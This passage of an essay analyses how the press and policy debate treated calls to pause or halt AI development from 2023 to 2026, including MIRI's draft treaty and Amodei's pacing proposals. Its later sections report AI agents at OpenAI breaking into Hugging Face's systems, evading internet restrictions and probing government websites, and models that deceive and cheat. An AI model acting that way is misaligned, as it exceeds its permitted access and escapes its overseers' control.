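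Editors had good reason to lead with Musk, since few readers would have heard of Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, but some journalists treated the letter as his. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), a reprint of an April Washington Post article, refers to "Musk's open letter" and "the six-month pause proposed by Musk". FLI's staff had written the letter; Musk signed it, and his foundation gave FLI money. Treating him as the author made his motives the obvious subject, and the article mentions a suspicion that he wanted time to catch up with an AI laboratory of his own. Such coverage could hardly convey the views of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, who mostly wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI and had little hope of a pause.

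Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), published on the day of the briefing, quoted the letter's request exactly but gave more space to whether it could work. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, said people talked about pulling the plug but she wasn't sure there was "a single plug". Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, wrongly complained that the letter contained no literal proposals; it listed several things for governments to do. Daniel Castro, of a think tank partly funded by the technology industry, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage.

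Axios didn't mention Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI, who thought the letter's six-month pause was far too little. The pause was therefore the most drastic proposal its readers saw, and the opponents they read about thought it unnecessary or impossible.

### "Calls for bombing data centers"

Other journalists covered Yudkowsky's article mainly for what it said about airstrikes. Futurism headlined its report "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI". The report was better than its headline, explaining that Yudkowsky praised the letter's signatories but thought they were asking for too little, and quoting his plan to limit the compute anyone could use for training. But it also said he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", though he rejected attacks by individuals, which that phrase would cover.

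Vice presented Yudkowsky's proposal as a preference for nuclear war over advanced AI. This is a fair account of his priorities if one believes, as he did, that advanced AI would kill everyone, but it sounds insane to a reader who doesn't. Vice quoted his sentence about nuclear risk in full, along with his request that nobody treat the matter as a conflict between nations, but then suggested that the United States and China were the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres. In Yudkowsky's plan they would be allies, and the threat was meant for a country that stayed outside the agreement.

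Some coverage mentioned the airstrikes and still described the rest of the policy proposal. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication for data center operators, also put the airstrike in its headline, but alongside the proposed ban on large GPU clusters. Its first sentence listed a cap on compute and the tracking of GPU sales before mentioning airstrikes.

At the other extreme, the newsletter writer Mike Solana mocked the "AI doomer suggestion we start bombing data centers". His headline, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, repeats the idea as a slogan. Solana presented a threat against countries that defied a treaty as a plan to begin bombing now, and attributed it to people who feared AI in general.

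These reports did distinguish Yudkowsky's halt from the letter's voluntary six-month pause, since the mention of airstrikes made the two hard to confuse. However, most of the headlines described how governments would enforce the agreement without explaining what it was. Yudkowsky had made this mistake easy by describing the airstrikes so vividly and the treaty so briefly.

When Futurism later reported on another of his interviews, it still identified him as someone who had "previously called for bombing machine learning data centers". TIME described his proposal as a total halt in a profile, and reported that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" but had begun giving many more interviews when people listened.

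### Rival factions

By the end of March, some journalists had noticed that the people warning about AI disagreed with one another. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) mentioned the proposals for a six-month moratorium and an airstrike in consecutive sentences, and observed that some people wanted caution while others wanted to stop indefinitely. But it sorted the critics by what worried them: killer robots, lost jobs, bias, privacy or national security. It put Yudkowsky under killer robots, alongside *The Terminator*, though his argument requires only a very capable system that doesn't care about people, not robots or malice.

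One of Semafor's two writers argued that preventing the development of AI would effectively halt technological progress, and that bans on its use would fail as the Luddites had. But both proposals restricted the training of new models, and neither would have stopped a bank or a hospital from using the software it already had. The other writer blamed the attention to extinction on a small group of rich donors connected with effective altruism, and mentioned the $10 million that Musk gave FLI in 2015.

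The Washington Post's guide did better at the start, saying that Musk and others had called for a six-month pause and that Yudkowsky "went further", demanding a worldwide shutdown. Its one significant mistake was to say that he wanted American airstrikes on foreign data centres. He had proposed an alliance with a rule that applied to everyone.

The guide then divided the AI world into four groups. "AI Safety" wanted to make systems do what people intend, "AGI Believers" were excited about building human-level AI, "AI Doomers" expected it to kill everyone, and "AI Ethicists" cared about harms that were already happening. It noted that the groups overlapped and that insiders disagreed about basic definitions.

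A person's group was a poor indicator of whether they wanted to stop AI. Many people in "AI Safety" worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and few of them had asked for a pause. Nate Soares ran MIRI and shared most of Yudkowsky's views, which would make him a doomer, yet he had signed the letter. Timnit Gebru, one of the ethicists, had criticised the letter, but according to the guide, she told the European Parliament of the need for a "slow AI movement". So people in three of the four groups wanted AI to slow down in some sense.

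In September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) again sorted people by their motives. Such articles are useful for finding out who funds whom. The Post's guide, for example, reports that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. But people's motives are a poor guide to which policies they support. Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton both feared extinction, yet only Yudkowsky was campaigning for a halt.

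### "Doomers" against "accelerationists"

Journalists were calling Yudkowsky a doomer by the end of spring 2023. Futurism credits the word to Ellen Huet of Bloomberg, who used it after Yudkowsky argued with Sam Altman on Twitter. By late 2023, commentators often contrasted doomers with accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, and he returned within a week. The board said that he was not consistently candid with it, and it did not call for a pause when it announced the dismissal. Reporters could easily describe the episode as a battle between safety advocates and accelerationists, because some board members had ties to effective altruism and Altman was building AI very quickly. But Altman had signed the extinction statement in May and asked senators to license AI companies, so the accelerationist label fit him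 poorly.

A Prospect column urged readers to recoil from "far-fetched doomer or accelerationist scenarios" and think about the harms of systems already in use. Farrell's essay for The Economist, *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), wrote about AI's prophets in religious terms. One reader objected that inventing factions and reducing arguments to labels was "a Crayola line drawing of a complex nature scene".

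The reader had a point, because a choice between faster and slower leaves out how long a stop would last and what would end it. Yudkowsky would be labeled a doomer, and so, presumably, would Paul Christiano, who thought a global pause would be safest but supported policies that let companies continue until a test found danger. Using the same label for both would hide their disagreement, which had been discussed at length on the forums that autumn.

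### The pause expires

The six months ended on 22 September. The day before, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed developments since March, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law. It recommended that governments register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems, and license their deployment only if developers proved them "safe, secure, and ethical".

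Eight prominent signatories contributed statements, and none asked the laboratories to start the pause late or repeat it. Four of the eight were pleased that governments had started to pay attention. Russell, who had once imagined humanity sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had announced their arrival, wrote that people had now come back and read the email. Gary Marcus was less impressed, pointing out that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to disclosing its training data.

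FLI's new demand was conditional and had no time limit, since a company would wait for a licence until it proved that its system was safe. It was also weaker than the letter in one respect, because the letter would have stopped companies from training larger models, while the licence applied to deployment. A company could presumably train the model first and apply afterwards.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described part of this change. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the coming British summit offered the best chance of "slowing down" AI, which Axios called a "subtle reframing" of the six-month pause. He argued that governments could slow AI releases, citing China, where chatbots already needed regulators' approval. Axios concluded that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be winning in the longer term, since the debate had deepened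 public unease. That is possible, but the article offered no way to separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT or the extinction statement.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the pause letter's organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. "It hurts the cause," he said. Most of the safety advocates regarded the letter as the moderate proposal.

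"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Semafor (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He said his main goal had been to let people discuss slowing AI without fear of being called Luddite scaremongers, and that by this measure the letter had succeeded overwhelmingly. Jaan Tallinn similarly said in FLI's statement that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded.

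People whose demand has failed have an obvious reason to say they never expected it to succeed. In April, Tegmark had defended the pause as something laboratories could and should do, without describing it as a way to start a conversation. Still, his later statement that he had not expected a pause fits what many signatories said at the time, and it is not dishonest to ask for something one doesn't expect to get. Journalists who wrote about whether the laboratories had paused were therefore judging the letter by an outcome its organiser had never expected.

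By September Tegmark wanted safety standards that would themselves cause a pause. He compared them to American drug regulation, under which a company that needs more time to show that a medicine is safe has to wait longer. Albergotti asked whether it would be too late once a company had built something to test. Tegmark answered that governments also restrict research on dangerous viruses before anyone has a product to sell. He suggested starting with the large GPU clusters, which few companies could supply and which people could detect from space because they used so much power. He also wanted companies to be liable for harm. Liability would be useless after an extinction, but he expected smaller disasters first, and being liable for those might make companies more cautious.

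Models that ran on less hardware did not reassure him. He said the human brain does comparably difficult work on about 20 watts, so people would eventually do the same in silicon. This is a problem for his own proposal, because inspectors looking for enormous buildings won't find small ones.

Tegmark told the Guardian that models more powerful than the existing ones had to be "put on pause until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* reported the remark as a continuation of his campaign. It partly was, but "pause" now meant a stop that might last for years. Of these articles, only Axios's reported that the demand had changed.

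The table shows how each approach dealt with the three kinds of stop.

| Approach | Time-limited pause | Conditional pause | Indefinite halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous signatories | Usually stated, sometimes as a "ban" | Absent | Absent |
| Bombing data centres | Mentioned in some reports, as what Yudkowsky rejected | Absent | Distinct, but reduced to its enforcement |
| Rival factions | Stated at the start | Absent | Stated at the start, then lost among beliefs and motives |
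| Doomers against accelerationists | No separate place | No separate place | No separate place |
| Six-month retrospectives | Stated, as something that had not happened | Described by Tegmark, still under the name "pause" | Absent |

The confusion has persisted in academic writing too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) groups the March letter and the May extinction statement together as "The Pause letters", although the statement did not call for a pause. It also repeats the complaint that some leading signatories ran companies and had the power to stop. That was true of the statement, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the letter.

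### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Many critics thought the press was giving extinction too much attention. Nature told readers in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A week later, a Washington Post article on AI safety at elite universities called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

Researchers who counted news stories found that extinction was a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted AI news from six regions by the dangers it mentioned. Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of the North American sample and 9.0% of the European sample, which was among the highest shares of any region. In the North American sample, risks to society appeared in 50.9%, and legal risks and risks to rights in 32.9%. These shares measure how often journalists mentioned a danger,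 and one front-page story about human extinction may have more influence than several about copyright.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared the language of news stories before and after ChatGPT's release. It found far more coverage after the release, including at outlets that had barely covered AI before, and a larger share of mentions in sentences that contained quotations or comments. This fits a year in which many AI stories reported what well-known people had said. The study can't show what caused the change. Both studies classify coverage by topic or language, so they don't show how often journalists confused a pause with a halt.

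Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on readers. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about extinction, one about present harms such as bias, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

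Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and in the third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

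This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop readers from worrying about bias. It is less relevant to the claim that talk of extinction diverts money and legislators' time, which a survey of readers can't measure. The participants also saw warnings without remedies, so the survey didn't compare responses to a six-month pause with responses to airstrikes.

Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read short texts on safety. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best.

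### Did Yudkowsky discredit the moderates?

Some advocates feared that Yudkowsky would make everyone who worried about AI look like a crank, which would be a negative radical flank effect. Others, including Holly Elmore, expected a positive one, in which large demands make smaller ones look reasonable.

Each side could point to examples. Solana attributed the idea of bombing data centres to AI doomers in general, which is how a negative effect would begin. On the other side, Jean-Pierre answered a question about the letter seriously, then laughed minutes later when Doocy raised the halt. Her answer came first, so the contrast can't have helped the letter. Within two months the heads of the leading laboratories had also signed a statement about extinction, but they had other reasons to speak, including the public attention that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought.

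The best experiments on the general question are about other movements. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

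| Average support for the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (different scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates in both experiments by about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between respondents. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Both radical aims and radical tactics made the group that adopted them less popular.

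Yudkowsky's aims were radical, but his tactics were writing an article and giving interviews. The policy he wanted included airstrikes by an alliance of governments, but he rejected violence by activists. If the result carries over to AI, his proposal should have made little difference to support for a six-month pause. But some people saw only a headline about an expert who "calls for bombing data centers", and they may have pictured something closer to the stone-throwers. In that case, the experiments suggest that he made the moderates look slightly better.

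The result may not carry over to the AI debate. Simpson and colleagues showed people the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison, and they warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the moderates and radicals are one group. Reporters for Mediaite and The Independent had already blurred the two AI groups without meaning any harm. The groups also overlapped, since Soares had signed the letter and Tegmark had recommended Yudkowsky's article. A British survey taken before and after Just Stop Oil's motorway protests suggests that radicals can help and hurt a cause at once. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, but people who had felt little connection with a moderate climate group tended to become less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about the protests.

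No published study appears to have measured a radical flank effect in the debate over pausing AI. A researcher could do so by showing the TIME article to some people but not others, then asking all of them about the letter. The closest evidence is an informal survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Each American participant saw one item of news coverage and said, before and after, how likely they were to vote for a temporary pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The group that saw Yudkowsky's article became more willing to vote for the pause, so the article doesn't seem to have put them off the milder demand. People who saw a CNN item also became more willing, so any coverage of the danger may have had this effect. The survey tested reactions to Yudkowsky's article itself, but many other people knew of it only from a headline about bombs or a joke at the White House.

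## What became of the two demands, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, announced that it would put public advocacy ahead of alignment research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. That May it said its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which Yudkowsky had already demanded in a magazine article.

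### The book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Most of the book gives the reasons that the TIME article had left out. They argue that developers grow an AI rather than design it, so training can leave it with goals nobody chose. They also tell a fictional story about an AI that escapes its makers' control and kills everyone. They propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

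That autumn MIRI's researchers also wrote out the halt as a draft international agreement.

| Term | Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date | No end date, but meant to last until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |
| Members | An alliance of governments | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Limit on training | A ceiling of unstated size, lowered over the years | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, supervision from 10<sup>22</sup> |
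| Chips | Shut down the large clusters, track every GPU sold | Any cluster stronger than 16 H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023) goes to a monitored site |
| Research | Not mentioned | Ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify |
| Existing models | Not mentioned | People keep using them |
| Force | Airstrike on a rogue data centre, at some risk of nuclear war | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military action, against members and outsiders |

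The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters reinforces its limit on training. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen of them would therefore need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the ban quickly. The training limit is strict, at about a twentieth of the compute Epoch estimated for GPT-4. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, after five years one operation would achieve as much as 243 do today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, whereas the TIME article had not proposed restricting research.

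MIRI's researchers argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They do not claim that the halt must last for decades, and they say governments can shorten it later. One critic thought a ban on research would slow alignment work too, because researchers benefit from having smarter models to study and to use as assistants. Somebody replied that the international authority could approve large experiments when safety researchers showed they needed them. This would work only if officials could tell alignment research from research that makes AI more powerful, and the two often overlap.

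*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which Yudkowsky published on LessWrong, summarises the agreement: the expensive chips that train and run large AIs would be kept in a few data centres under international supervision.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved towards the demand for a halt in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists in the world, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults opposed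 creating superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

In March 2023 FLI had asked companies to stop for six months. It now wanted a ban with no time limit, and no company could by itself meet the conditions for lifting it. If a "broad" consensus had to include people like Yudkowsky, the ban could last as long as the halt he had called for.

But the statement covers much less than either Yudkowsky's halt or FLI's letter. The letter would have stopped the next model after GPT-4, while the statement lets companies train models a thousand times larger as long as nobody counts them as superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants to stop well short of superintelligence because he thinks nobody can tell where it begins. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide what counts as superintelligence, who would enforce the rule, or what the penalty would be.

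Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work. Scott Alexander answered that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. That is reasonable for a first step, but FLI had published detailed recommendations two and a half years earlier, and MIRI had a proposed treaty by the time FLI released its new statement. FLI could have endorsed either, but a vaguer text attracted more signatures, as it had in 2023.

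### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI already held that nobody should ever train a superintelligence if alignment turned out to be unsolvable. Stop AI, a smaller activist group formed in 2024, wants a permanent ban whether or not alignment is solved. The two groups therefore want the same policy unless somebody solves alignment. In practice they argued more about tactics. Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and were arrested, while PauseAI kept its protests legal.

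Both movements' street protests remained small. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, spoke there. PauseAI's British branch announced a "March Against AI Extinction" in London for 21 November.

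### Strikes on data centres as deterrence

The idea of attacking data centres returned in March 2025 in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

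If one country appears close to building a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear that it will use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. They can respond in stages, first by spying, then by covertly sabotaging the training run, then by cyberattacks on the data centre, and finally by missiles. A country that expects this response has little reason to start building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make the stages clear in advance, and suggested putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

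Yudkowsky's proposed strike would enforce an agreement that also binds the countries carrying it out. The deterrence plan has no such agreement, and each country acts for its own security. A country may keep training its own models as long as its rivals do not think it is making a bid for dominance. The plan depends on the kind of rivalry Yudkowsky had wanted governments to avoid when he asked them to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". Its three proponents considered a moratorium toothless without verification, and doubted that armies would give up the dangerous abilities they most wanted.

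The threat is easier to believe than Yudkowsky's, because a government that fears its rival has reason to carry it out even if it doesn't share his view of alignment. But without an agreed limit, a country can't know how much training its rivals will tolerate. Yudkowsky thought many wars had started because one country failed to predict what would make another use force.

Some people who had winced at the TIME article reacted calmly to the new version. One reader familiar with national security policy pointed out that American officials already accept physical attacks as a response to some cyberattacks, and couldn't see why AI policy specialists treated the subject as a gaffe. Another thought Yudkowsky would have reassured such officials if he had described the gradual steps before an airstrike. The criticism is fair, though Yudkowsky later explained that he was writing for the public on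 a day's notice. The new plan described what governments would try before they used missiles.

### The dispute over law and force in 2026

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence and intimidation.

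Three days later Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He had said in 2023 that violence by individuals would not work, and he now explained why. He argued that a halt has to hold everywhere, and that no company, researcher or building is indispensable. If someone ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people, because everyone would still die, slightly later.

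He also argued that law is morally different from violence because a good law makes force predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger with a truck bomb. He complained that opponents had invented the phrase "bombing datacenters" and attributed it to him, when he had written about a rogue data centre outside a working ban.

The airstrike remained part of his plan. If North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear weapons, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the United States and China threaten to destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. This is the hardest case for his distinction, since North Korea might never have signed the agreement. The strike would be predictable, but lawful only in the sense that the countries threatening it had agreed on it among themselves.

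Yudkowsky saw little value in national bans. When supporters of an American ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations.

A critic on LessWrong agreed with him about individual violence but argued that international law could do no better. North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make such weapons. The critic thought AI would be harder to police than uranium because a government could spread training over thousands of ordinary servers, and concluded that careful countries would stop while dishonest ones continued.

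Others replied that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty might have slowed it down. They argued that a delay that long could be enough to solve alignment. They also doubted that scattered servers could replace a large data centre, because the chips have to exchange data very quickly.

The critic's better argument was that a country will cheat if it expects to win by building superintelligence first. Many leaders do expect the first to build it to win, whereas Cold War leaders expected to lose a nuclear war even if they struck first. In Katja Grace's game, a country that expects to win is a player who puts the chance of doom near zero. MIRI's inspectors might catch such a player, but the agreement would not last unless most of the great powers came to fear superintelligence itself.

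That spring, supporters of a pause complained that opponents would not discuss any of this. In Scott Alexander's March dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent keeps insisting that a pause would be unilateral, however often the supporter says it would not. Several readers called the opponent a straw man, though one found the exchange close to what the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks actually said. In *AI #161 Part 2*, Mowshowitz wrote that discussion was especially repetitive when somebody used the word "pause", whether or not they supported one. A more useful reply came from a reader who asked what supporters would do if China refused, and suspected that many would want to stop anyway, as some were saying by the autumn.

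### "Pacing" and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing such development.

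The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, which Mowshowitz thought was why so many had signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he praised them for separating preparation for a slowdown from the decision to slow down, and for avoiding the words "pause" and "shutdown". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter. Only a handful of people at the leading laboratories had signed FLI's letter in 2023.

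Supporters of a permanent stop were less impressed. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a writer who had once made a "pause button" his main recommendation called it "wholly inadequate". He warned that AI might escape control, and that even obedient machines that could do all human work would be dangerous in a world ruled partly by despots. Alignment research, he argued, could not fix the second problem.

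During a test in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards.

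In late September OpenAI stopped training again after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training when it was confident it had better safeguards.

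These were the first widely reported pauses at the frontier, and neither did what the 2023 letter had asked. The August pause was shorter than six months, and OpenAI's rivals kept working through both. The September pause was conditional, like the one Anthropic promised in 2023, a promise it dropped in February 2026, but OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it was met. Still, OpenAI gave up some time on its best models, which is better evidence of willingness to stop than a promise about models it had no plans to train.

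### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law forbade such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

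Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Because current models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, he thought an extra year or two would now be far more valuable. His argument is close to Nora Belrose's objection to an early pause, and to the case for a Surgical Pause just before AI becomes dangerous.

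He is probably right that researchers learn more from the later models. But FLI had also wanted time for governments to build ways of monitoring large training runs, which did not require better models. Three years later, more than a thousand people in the industry were asking for the same kind of tools because they still did not exist.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed. Altman, too, promised to admit independent evaluators, Demis Hassabis supported the general direction, and Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". They were answering a milder request than the letter's, and the public was paying attention. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, in a post that drew more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*.

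Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that casting doubt on AI could help China. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, in Beijing, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had made that charge easier to make by wanting to keep American export controls on chips during negotiations.

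By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits. Neither agreement limited the training of AI models.

Other Americans wanted more than pacing. Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The bill would specify an enforcer and a penalty, which FLI's statement did not, but it would apply only in the United States. In the New York Times, Ezra Klein called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

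### The waiting period

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of development by barring a company from using a significantly better model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it. A government agency could extend the wait, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

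Anthropic would begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Axios also covered the delay, in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

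Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimated how long each measure would delay two milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). The first column shows the delay in reaching AI that can do all AI research, and the second shows the delay in reaching AI that can do nearly all office work. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

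| Measure | AI research | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every new model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in training, which made the headlines, would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. A company that postpones one training run can keep improving its methods and its other models in the meantime. Mowshowitz had expected a six-month pause to have little direct effect for the same reason. The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

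Outsiders could not easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The blogger accepted that there had been some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, but noted that Anthropic alone decided when it was ready to resume. The company also decided what counted as safety research, which was exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators might eventually resolve these doubts, but Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving them the full access they had promised.

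Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined. Such a pause would remove Amodei's first reason, so the other two would have to justify continuing development.

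The table applies the five questions about any stop to the main proposals and pauses since 2024.

| Proposal or pause | How long? | Which systems? | What ends it? | Who enforces it? | With what force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | No end date | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research towards superintelligence | Members' judgement that the danger has passed | Coalition led by the US and China | Inspections, sabotage, military strikes |
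| Statement on Superintelligence | No end date | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stop AI | Permanent | AGI and beyond | Nothing | Governments | Law |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No general stop | A rival's bid for dominance | The rival gives up | Each country for itself | Cyberattacks, then missiles |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No stop yet | Automated AI development | Not stated | Governments, with tools still to be built | Not stated |
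| OpenAI's pauses | About two weeks, then no fixed term | Its own most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards | OpenAI | None |
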